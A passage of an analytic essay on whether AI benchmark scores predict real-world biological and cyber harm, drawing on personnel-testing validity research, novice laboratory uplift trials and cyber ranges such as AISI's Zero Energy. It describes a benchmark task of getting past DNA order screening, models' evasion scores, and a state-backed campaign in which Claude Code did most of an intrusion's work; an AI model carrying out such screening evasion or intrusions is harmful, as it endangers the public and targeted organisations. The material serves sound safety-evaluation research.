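| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Combining several tests averages out what is peculiar to each one and leaves what they share. An employer who will use only one test has much more reason to care which one it is.

If every test correlates 0.3 with performance on the job, either battery's total will correlate 4 × 0.3/√10, or about 0.38, with it. Murphy, Dzieweczynski and Zhang (2009), in *Positive Manifold Limits the Relevance of Content-Matching Strategies*, showed that the same reasoning applies beyond mental tests to tests of physical coordination, interview ratings, questionnaires about applicants' life histories, job knowledge tests and work samples, provided they correlate positively with one another and with the criterion.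 They concluded that almost all possible batteries would then have similar validities, whether or not their content matched the job.

The words "almost all" matter because they describe batteries chosen at random, and an employer doesn't choose at random. Suppose the tests in a large pool have an average correlation of 0.3 with performance, and about two-thirds of them fall between 0.25 and 0.35. In a random battery of four, strong and weak tests would partly cancel out, and about 95% of such batteries would have a validity between 0.32 and 0.44. But if matching the content reliably picked out tests with a correlation of 0.35 and avoided those with 0.25, the matched battery would have a validity of 0.44 and the unmatched one 0.32, which is a useful difference.

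The correlation of 0.8 between the totals also doesn't mean that the batteries predict performance equally well. If one total correlates 0.5 with performance, the other's correlation with performance could in principle be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. The batteries predict equally well only if their tests are about equally related to performance. Positive manifold makes large differences less likely, but Murphy's argument also depends on his empirical claim that matching tests to the content of the task doesn't identify the better predictors.

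### What the commentators said

The journal published twelve commentaries on Murphy's article. Robert Guion, who had titled a 1977 article *Content Validity—The Source of My Discontent*, agreed with him. Others thought Murphy had defined validity too narrowly.

*Coherent Conceptualization Is Useful for Many Things* (Binning and LeBreton, 2009) defends the conceptual role of content, using theory that John Binning had largely worked out with Gerald Barrett in 1989. An employer wants to infer how well a person will do the whole job, but a criterion such as a supervisor's rating measures only part of it. A correlation with that rating can count as evidence only after someone has judged that the rating covers the right work. For example, if a manager rates typists only on pages per day, a test of raw speed will predict the ratings well but fail to identify typists whose letters all have to be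 retyped.

That argument seems right, and it is compatible with most of Murphy's. Murphy was discussing how to choose a test once there is a criterion, but choosing the criterion requires a judgment about content. Researchers have to make the same kind of judgment when they choose a proxy task for an uplift trial.

Tonowski (2009), in *"Content" Still Belongs With "Validity"*, called Murphy's thesis important but raised a series of "Yes, but" objections. One was that tests sometimes differ sharply in content, and then the relevant content is essential. Suppose an office needs someone who can read shorthand. A clever applicant who has never learned it will fail at the job but rank near the top on a battery of general tests, because shorthand requires specific training that most applicants haven't had. Positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different ability tests to correlate positively,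 depends on the population and the tests, so it may not hold when some people have been taught a skill and others haven't.

Tonowski also pointed out that many people outside psychology don't think a correlation is either necessary or sufficient for validity. A court or a rejected applicant may reasonably ask what a test has to do with the work. He suspected that Murphy's thesis would matter most for methods that apply one job's validity evidence to another. Employers who use these methods usually compare the jobs or their components to decide whether the evidence still applies. If content matters as little as Murphy believed, a detailed comparison may be unnecessary. The similarity index that Vaccaro and colleagues propose for AI proxy tasks relies on the same kind of comparison.

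Murphy replied in *Is Content-Related Evidence Useful in Validating Selection Tests?* (2009). He accepted that "content validity" had several meanings and that psychologists should be clear about what they can infer from examining a test's content. But he wrote that the twelve papers contained very little evidence that content validation, as psychologists usually practise it, shows whether people who do well on a test will do well on the job. In his view, content is best used to develop hypotheses about how scores relate to a criterion. Testing those hypotheses requires data on the criterion.

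Later research has qualified the view of general ability behind some of the studies he cited. In 2019, *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* still recommended general mental ability tests for all types of jobs and described them as probably the best single predictor. But its estimates of their validity were smaller than earlier ones, which leaves more room for other tests to improve predictions. According to HumRRO, a personnel research organisation, a re-analysis led by the psychologist Paul Sackett found that structured interviews may predict job performance better than cognitive ability does. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same planned questions, often about the work itself. The finding gives some support to using job-related content, but interviews also differ from written tests in format, so the comparison doesn't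 isolate the effect of matching the test to the job.

Hough and Oswald (2023), in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, discuss a different kind of match, between a trait and the outcome it should affect. An employer might use verbal and mathematical skill to predict technical performance, and conscientiousness to predict misconduct at work. A test can match an outcome in this way without resembling the job. Similarly, an AI evaluator would decide whether the feared outcome depends on knowledge, planning or something else, and then choose a test of that ability, even if none of its questions are about weapons.

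### The general factor in AI scores

Murphy's argument applies to AI only if models that do well on one test also do well on others, and they mostly do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which the average correlation between tests was 0.56 and 0.73. In July 2026, Zhu took scores on twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Every pair was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79, the value in the last row of the table above. With that average, total scores on two batteries of four tests each would correlate at about 0.94.

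Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few hidden factors that could explain why scores rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used a related method on 19 models and five benchmarks, and its figure was 90%. How many more factors researchers find depends on their rules for counting them. Zhu recounts that one team found three factors in 27 tasks and another found eight in 44 benchmarks. A strong general factor can therefore exist alongside several narrower abilities.

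Much of the general factor reflects progress over time. In Zhu's data, release date alone explained about half of the variation in models' scores on the main factor. After he adjusted every benchmark for release date, that factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This 14.9-point fall is uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall. Kearns had made a similar adjustment to an older leaderboard, removing the part of each score that a model's scale would predict. According to Zhu, this reduced the average correlation between items from 0.64 to 0.48.

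A correlation of 0.48 is still enough for Murphy's purposes, because the totals of two four-test batteries would correlate at about 0.79. But a developer deciding about a new model usually compares it with a few recent ones, which are all fairly capable. If general ability varies half as much among those models as in the whole population, a correlation of 0.8 between a general score and a biology score will fall to about 0.55. A developer who relied on the population figure would overestimate how well general scores distinguish recent models.

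Some skills may also not follow the general pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on a coding benchmark and a difficult test of general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04, though this estimate may rest on very few models, since the minimum for calculating a correlation was five. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assigned each model a single capability score, which predicted benchmark results well, but it also found models with specialised strengths. It cites a separate analysis whose second component was "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's Claude models. These differences arose without anyone trying to separate the skills.

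### What a matched test adds for AI

Zhu's collection includes four economic benchmarks meant to represent paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps. These look quite different from the academic tests but correlate with them almost as strongly as with one another. When Zhu held out each economic benchmark in turn, a simple average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of its variation, and using several factors instead explained 81%.

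Murphy would expect this pattern, but the average included the other three economic benchmarks. Measuring how well purely academic tests predict economic scores would require holding out all four at once, which Zhu calls the sharper test but did not do.

He also describes a study by Wan and colleagues that comes closer to testing whether matching helps. They built benchmarks for particular occupations and tested whether these predicted scores on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, better than general benchmarks did. The occupational benchmarks predicted at least as well in most comparisons. However, the study used only ten models. With so few, a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.98, so it can't be distinguished from one of 0.8. The result is a reason to keep testing matched benchmarks, but it is weak evidence that matching improved the predictions.

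The most direct evidence for biology comes from the research organisation RAND. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on answering biology questions and writing instructions for common laboratory techniques. Performance correlated with general reasoning ability. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3, both now old, scored highest. Eleven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, since even a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.38 to 0.95.

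The RAND result suggests that a high score on a specialised biology test may partly reflect general reasoning. Evaluators who presented such a score as independent confirmation of a general test's result would be counting some of the same evidence twice. A benchmark like B3, which is built from a list of the tasks an attack requires, would probably rank many general-purpose models in much the same order as a good biology exam would.

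All of these studies measure how well scores predict other scores. The personnel studies used supervisors' ratings or performance records as the criterion, but a benchmark can't serve as the criterion for a claim about harm. Two tests may correlate strongly because models can answer both from text, even if neither is closely related to what a novice can do in a laboratory. Murphy's argument therefore doesn't justify replacing biological tests with general ones. It does remove a reason for confidence in the biological tests, because their resemblance to an attack is weak evidence that they predict harm better.

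### Ranking models and crossing a threshold

An employer with ten vacancies can use a good ranking to choose the ten best applicants, but a developer with a capability threshold needs to know whether a model can do something, regardless of how it ranks against other models.

Even a perfect correlation between models' general scores and their success rates on a hazardous step doesn't show how high those rates are. Models with general scores of 50, 60 and 70 might complete the step 1%, 2% and 3% of the time, or 30%, 60% and 90%, and a developer would need very different safeguards in the two cases. Finding out which case is real requires testing the step, or something known to track it. This is a strong reason to derive test items from the task, even if those items are no better at ranking models.

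A developer could instead calibrate the general score by measuring how often several models complete the step and fitting a curve. Prediction errors would still matter near the threshold. In Zhu's data, predictions of economic scores from the simple average had a typical error of about 0.47 standard deviations. If a prediction with errors of that size put a model half a standard deviation below a threshold, the model would have about a 15% chance of being above it. For a severe harm, that chance may be too high to justify skipping the direct test.

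Developers can also remove a chosen skill from a model and leave the rest, which no employer can do to an applicant. They can filter hazardous biology out of the training data, or train a finished model to lose it. Nathaniel Li and colleagues published a method of the second kind with the WMDP question set. In their experiments, scores on the hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions fell close to the level of guessing, while scores on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed. Developers can also strengthen a chosen skill by training a modest general model on a large amount of specialised biological data.

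Filtering by only some developers is enough to weaken positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different tests to correlate positively. Suppose general and biological scores correlate at 0.9 among ordinary models. Suppose also that half of the developers, chosen without regard to how capable their models are, filter enough biology out of their training data to lower the biological score by two standard deviations. The correlation across all the models then falls to about 0.64. A general score would badly overrate the filtered models' knowledge of biology, much as a general test overrates a clever applicant who can't read shorthand.

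A test can show whether the removal of hazardous knowledge worked only if it has the right content, so the developer has to choose that content carefully. If the same list of hazardous topics guides both the filter and the test, both will miss any topic that isn't on the list. The model will then fail the test, as intended, but may still know about the missing topics. An evaluator who writes the items from a separate task analysis has a better chance of finding that remaining knowledge.

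## Do biology scores predict what people achieve in a laboratory?

AI models now beat human experts on several biology tests. If those scores predict practical help, novices who use these models in a laboratory should get noticeably further than novices who don't. In the largest randomised trial to test this, whose results Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict, novices with mid-2025 models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices with only the internet.

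### How models and experts scored

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology experiments. On this and similar tests, each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no others. Guessing would succeed on about 6% of the four-statement questions and 0.1% of the ten-statement ones. Experts averaged 22% on the virology test, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The leading model in 2025 did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has the same format, experts averaged 31% and the mid-2025 models that Zhang and colleagues tested averaged 41%.

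The experts' low averages partly reflect the test conditions. They had 15 to 30 minutes for a question they had never seen and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. A virologist with a failing experiment would normally have days to think about it and could ask colleagues for help. So the comparison shows that models beat experts who have to answer hard questions quickly and without help from colleagues.

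Models also did well on the three agent tasks in ABC-Bench. Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or similar industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work and two years of Python programming. They paid $200 per task, allowed up to five hours, and checked screenshots for signs of AI use. Between 9 and 13 experts attempted each task.

| Task | Experts' average score | Models' scores |
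|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Writing code for a laboratory robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |
| Getting past the screening of DNA orders | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 |

Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. But only four of the eight models have a published score on the screening task, because the others always or nearly always refused.

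The human scores probably understate what biologists can do. All three tasks require code, and several experts lost marks through programming errors, but an expert would normally design DNA fragments with dedicated software or by hand. SecureBio suggests the screening task may be the most relevant to biosecurity because it depends more on biological creativity. Humans also did best against the models on that task, where one model ranked only at the 54th percentile of the experts.

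### Novices in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

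Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The team gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

The first task was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. Three core tasks followed: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling DNA, and using cells to produce a harmless virus. The last task was to measure an amount of RNA. Together the tasks represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the team chose unrelated, non-hazardous materials for each one so that nobody could combine their results into anything dangerous.

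The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the model group (5.2%) did so. The counts for single tasks below are calculated from the rates, differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | Internet only (of 76) | With models (of 77) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 | 63 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
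| Growing cells | 42 | 53 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 | 12 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 9 | 14 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference was closest to significance for growing cells (P = 0.059), where the model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant (80% against 63%). That result is less reliable because attendance came after the random assignment and might have depended on how the work was going. The team also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

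Few people finished the harder tasks, so the team also recorded how far each person got. It divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with AI access got that far. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so these 21 results aren't independent. A statistical model of the furthest step each person reached gives a fairer summary. In that analysis, the probability that AI access helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

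### What nine completions can reveal

If two more people in the model group had finished the core sequence, that group would have done better than the other. The interval for the ratio is about 0.25 to 2.6, so the main result is consistent with models more than doubling novices' success or reducing it.

The team had planned for much higher success rates, 19% (about 14 people) with the internet and 40% (about 31 people) with models. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

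The result is more informative about how many novices can do the work. Four successes out of 77 imply a true rate of about 2% to 13% for similar people using those models for eight weeks, which excludes the 40% the team had planned for. This is fairly clear evidence that mid-2025 models would not let most beginners complete such a sequence in that time, though the trial can't establish whether the models somewhat increased a small chance of success.

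Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks to estimate the benefit more precisely, using a statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison.

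The figure of 2.62 applies to a typical task and isn't a limit for every task. When 55% of people already succeed without help, as they did at growing cells, help can raise the rate by a factor of 1.8 at most. For a very hard task, the ratio could be much larger. Small gains might also compound, since three independent tasks with a ratio of 1.42 each would give an overall ratio of 2.9. The pooled analysis shows no sign of this, with an estimated ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together and an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

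These novices also had advantages that an attacker might lack. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified the DNA task. The participants never had to join the steps into one continuous project.

### Trials that end with a plan or an answer

In most other trials, people write something or solve a problem on a computer, which is cheaper and safer than laboratory work. The results of these trials vary a lot.

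| Trial | Participants | Task | Comparison group | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Written attack plan | Internet only | Models of summer 2023 | No significant difference in how workable the plans were |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students | Written answers on stages of an attack | Internet only | GPT-4 | Small gain in accuracy, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups of novices | Written plan for acquiring a weapon | Internet only | Claude Opus 4 | Reportedly 2.53 times the control group's score |
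| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Eight sets of computer-based biology tasks | Internet only | Several models, mostly from 2025 | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Amazon's trial, 2026 | 139 novices in the biology part | Written attack plan | Search engine | An unnamed model before release | No material uplift in biology |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Five laboratory tasks | Internet only | Leading models of mid-2025 | 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% |

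The RAND and OpenAI studies tested much weaker models, so they are now mostly of historical interest. Anthropic's result contributed to its decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. The 2.53 is a ratio of marks for written plans, so it doesn't mean 2.53 times as many people could have acquired a weapon.

Amazon's trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, was much larger, with 527 participants. They planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to revise an earlier plan. This strict rule reduces false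 alarms, but a model could provide a modest benefit and still be found to give no material uplift.

The same trial offers a small test of whether a model's apparent expertise predicts uplift. In 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, experts judged the model's instruction to be as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. In biology the figure was 19%, also without material uplift. Four fields and one model are too few to estimate a correlation, but the chemical result shows that people can receive expert-level instruction without producing clearly better plans. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the uplift that Amazon found is an improvement in how experts assessed written plans.

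Zhang and colleagues found by far the clearest benefit. They report in their abstract that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers with and without models. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts scored 22%. But only ten people took the question-based tests, and they alternated between working with and without models instead of being randomly assigned. Another 47 people with programming experience worked on the longer coding tasks.

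Models provided no benefit on one of those longer tasks, a virology design problem, where people scored 0.58 without them and 0.53 with them. The team had given everyone the scientific paper that describes the method, which may have left the models with less to add. It had also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, so the result isn't very reliable. But if supplying the paper does explain the result, some of the benefit in other tasks came from help finding information rather than help using it.

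### Why people gained less in the laboratory

The widest gap between a test score and a laboratory result was in DNA tasks. When Zhang's participants designed DNA fragments on a computer, those with models scored 0.78 and those without scored 0.17. When Hong's participants assembled DNA in the laboratory, 16% succeeded with models and 18% without. The tasks differ, since Hong's participants chose from fragments the team had already made and then did the physical work. But a developer who saw only the computer scores would have expected models to help a great deal in the laboratory.

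Hong and colleagues' results don't fit well with the obvious explanation, that people lacked hands-on skill and a trained eye, which a chatbot can't supply. If that were the main obstacle, models should help most with choosing methods and materials and least with the physical work. The results were closer to the opposite. The biggest gain in percentage points was in growing cells, which depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. In the DNA task, people with models asked for materials sooner but picked the right ones at about the same rate as everyone else. Choosing materials takes no dexterity, and the transcripts show that the models often suggested the wrong ones.

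Other evidence suggests that physical skill still matters. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues think that watching a demonstration may teach bench technique better than reading text. Liu and colleagues removed the need for manual skill by having OpenAI's o4-mini-high write the code for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA correctly in all three runs. This task was easier than the novices' because the team used a commercial kit with test DNA from the supplier, and a human assistant told the model where everything was and relayed any error messages. Three successes are also consistent with a true success rate as low as 29%.

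The robot runs went better than the benchmark's simulated version of the task. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model didn't always check its work in the simulation, whereas in the laboratory it kept correcting the script until the script ran. So a test score can understate practical performance as well as overstate it.

A different explanation is that novices can't get the models' best answers. If so, a model alone should outscore a novice using it, and Zhang and colleagues often found this. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. Exceptions included a very hard general exam, on which novices with models outscored every model alone. Novices also had trouble recognising wrong answers. When those with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

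Weak elicitation can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang's novices used the models poorly and still gained a lot. Hong and colleagues offer a reason why weak elicitation might matter more in a laboratory. In a test question, an expert has already identified the problem and described it in technical terms, whereas a beginner whose cells are dying has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and then ask about them. In Hong's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model.

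People who used the models more weren't significantly more successful at growing cells, but the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.71 to 2.73, so a strong relationship remains possible. People who were struggling may also have asked the models more questions, which would hide any benefit of using them.

Much of the gap may be due to chance, because the trial had low statistical power. If the models did help and the trial was too small to show it, a larger trial should find higher success rates in the model group. The results for partial progress lean in that direction. For growing cells, the odds ratio was about 1.8, with an interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.5. This overlaps with Zhang and colleagues' interval of 2.63 to 6.87, so chance could account for the difference between the two. For assembling DNA, the interval is only about 0.35 to 1.9, so even allowing for chance, the models helped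 less with that task than they helped Zhang's participants on average.

A larger trial of the same kind would be very expensive. If models raise completion of the core sequence by a factor of 1.42, from 6.6% to about 9.4%, researchers would need nearly 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used.

The models in the trial are also old now. Participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. If the models' limited knowledge was the obstacle, newer ones should help more, particularly with the DNA task, where bad advice was a known problem. The ABC-Bench scores that Liu and colleagues published give mixed evidence of such progress. Between versions 4 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet's score rose from 0.51 to 1.00 on the robot task but fell from 0.96 to 0.70 on designing DNA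 fragments, where the newer version also refused more than half the time. Model age also can't explain why the mid-2025 models fell short in the trial, since they were already outscoring experts on such tests at the time. By October 2026, no one had published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models, so the low completion rate is weak evidence about what novices could do with newer ones.

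### A trial that could separate the explanations

In Hong's trial, the same group had access to all the models, so the trial can't show whether a higher-scoring model helps more than a lower-scoring one. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to one of several models with very different biology scores, or to the internet alone, and give everyone the same laboratory tasks.

DNA assembly would be a good task to use, because nearly a fifth of the control group managed it and the models had plenty of room to help. With about 90 people per group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 18% to 36%. A study with four models and a control group would therefore need about 450 people, three times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Even if the models' scores were unrelated to the help they gave, the success rates would match the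 order of the scores about one time in 24, so even a perfect match would need to be replicated.

At least two of the models should have similar general ability but different biology scores, so that researchers can tell whether the biology test predicts anything that a general test doesn't. One model should also have freely available weights, so that researchers can reuse the same version in later trials and check whether a change in results came from newer models or different participants.

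Extra groups could test the other explanations. Some people could get several days of training with the models, which should raise their success if poor elicitation is the problem. Others could direct a skilled technician who follows their instructions but offers no advice. If models helped those people much more than they helped people doing their own bench work, hands-on skill would be the main obstacle. If the models still helped very little, the problem would more likely be their advice or the questions people asked.

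## Do cyber scores predict attacks on real systems?

Researchers can study cyber risk through real attacks as well as tests, whereas research on biological risk has to stop at harmless laboratory work. AI models did much of the work in several break-ins in 2025 and 2026, and researchers can compare these events with what models had scored in tests. This comparison is rougher than a planned study, mainly because records of break-ins rarely include failed attempts.

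### From recorded attacks to test items

Designers of cyber tests can start from a task analysis that defenders already use. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain divides an attack into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives, such as stealing data. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, lists techniques that attackers have used in practice.

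In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) also looked at how attackers use AI. They analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past breaches, to choose seven common types of attack, including phishing and malware. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that demand the most time, effort or skill from attackers, and picked 50 unpublished challenges that test the skills needed at those stages. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 11 of them. Its success rate was 40% on challenges such as avoiding detection, but only about 6% on exploiting software flaws.

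The DeepMind team's content evidence is stronger than that for the biological benchmark B3, because the team could study real attacks, while B3's experts had to deduce much of what an attack would involve. But the misuse records cover only known groups that used Google's own Gemini, so they leave out attackers who went unnoticed or preferred another model. They also show what people asked of the weaker models of the time, such as help researching known flaws or wording a deceptive email. Attackers may want quite different things from a model that can break into a network by itself. Although phishing is one of the seven types of attack, none of the three kinds of challenge that the team describes requires the model to deceive a person.

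Rodriguez and colleagues want to know how much a model lowers an attacker's costs at each stage of an attack, but their pilot measured how often the model solved challenges. They inferred the possible savings from those results. Checking that inference would take an uplift trial with professional testers.

### Puzzles and known flaws

The least realistic tests are isolated puzzles, in which the model looks for a string hidden in one flawed system. The best models can now solve nearly all of these puzzles. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. Once several models can complete a set, their scores on it no longer show which is most capable.

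Other tests use flaws from real software. *CyberGym* (2025) has 1,507 of them, from 188 projects. The model receives the unrepaired code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. *ExploitGym* (2026) gives the model an input that triggers a flaw, and the model has to turn it into a working attack that runs code without permission. Of the 898 instances in *ExploitGym*, 520 come from ordinary applications and software libraries, 185 from the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 from the Linux kernel.

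Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, gives the best early results on ExploitGym as 157 (17%) for Mythos Preview and 120 (13%) for GPT-5.5. By September, OpenAI was reporting 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

These sets contain real flaws that somebody has already found, which can raise scores a lot. In an older study that Siddik cites, GPT-4 exploited 87% of a group of serious known flaws when it had the published description of each, and 7% when it didn't. The age of the flaws also matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a set called ExploitBench, but 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The older flaws may have been in its training data, or the newer set may be harder. The lower score is probably a better guide to attacks on organisations that install fixes promptly, but the 100% may be closer for the many that don't.

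The CyberGym team also had agents search 431 open-source projects for flaws, and the agents found 25 that nobody had known about. The number of such discoveries is a criterion that researchers can measure without harming anyone. If they measured it for many models under the same budget, they could test whether CyberGym scores predict it.

### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, built a more realistic exercise called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model,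 Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. That isn't clear evidence of improvement, because with so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had never completed, so it probably was better.

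The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and it didn't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the test couldn't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The Last Ones exercise also began after the attacker had got in, so it didn't test how attackers gain access. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found 88% of incidents at large organisations started in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote services, all of which are ways of gaining access.

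AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route for the model to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI announced on 1 December that two had, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of 12 are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, which is still far above what AISI expected.

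The simulated network, Zero Energy, had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff or incident responders. It also had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that most companies accumulate, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake let them reach internal systems they were supposed to break into first. Some of these differences made the exercise easier than a real attack, and others may have made it harder. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He also warned that the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

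A separate evaluation supports his caution. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the security company Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51% on evasion, the ability to work without being noticed. The same models scored 100% and 0% on Zero Energy. Evasion apparently didn't improve between them, so the jump on Zero Energy may overstate the change in danger to a company with people watching its network. Irregular did find that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, though not those with the strongest defences.

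| Test | Where the model starts | What counts as success | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated puzzle | One flawed system | Finding a hidden string | Other machines, defenders |
| CyberGym | Description of a flaw, with the code | Triggering the flaw | Using the flaw in an attack |
| ExploitGym | An input that triggers a flaw | Running unauthorised code | Finding the flaw, moving through a network |
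| The Last Ones | Inside a weakly defended network | Full takeover | Getting in, defenders, defensive software |
| Zero Energy | Connected to a hardened network, without a login | Control of the research systems | Security staff, cloud services, real users |

### What earlier scores implied about real break-ins

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a spying campaign by a group it later called GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Knutsson reports in *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine* that investigators estimated Claude did 80–90% of the work, though it sometimes invented login details or mistook public information for secrets.

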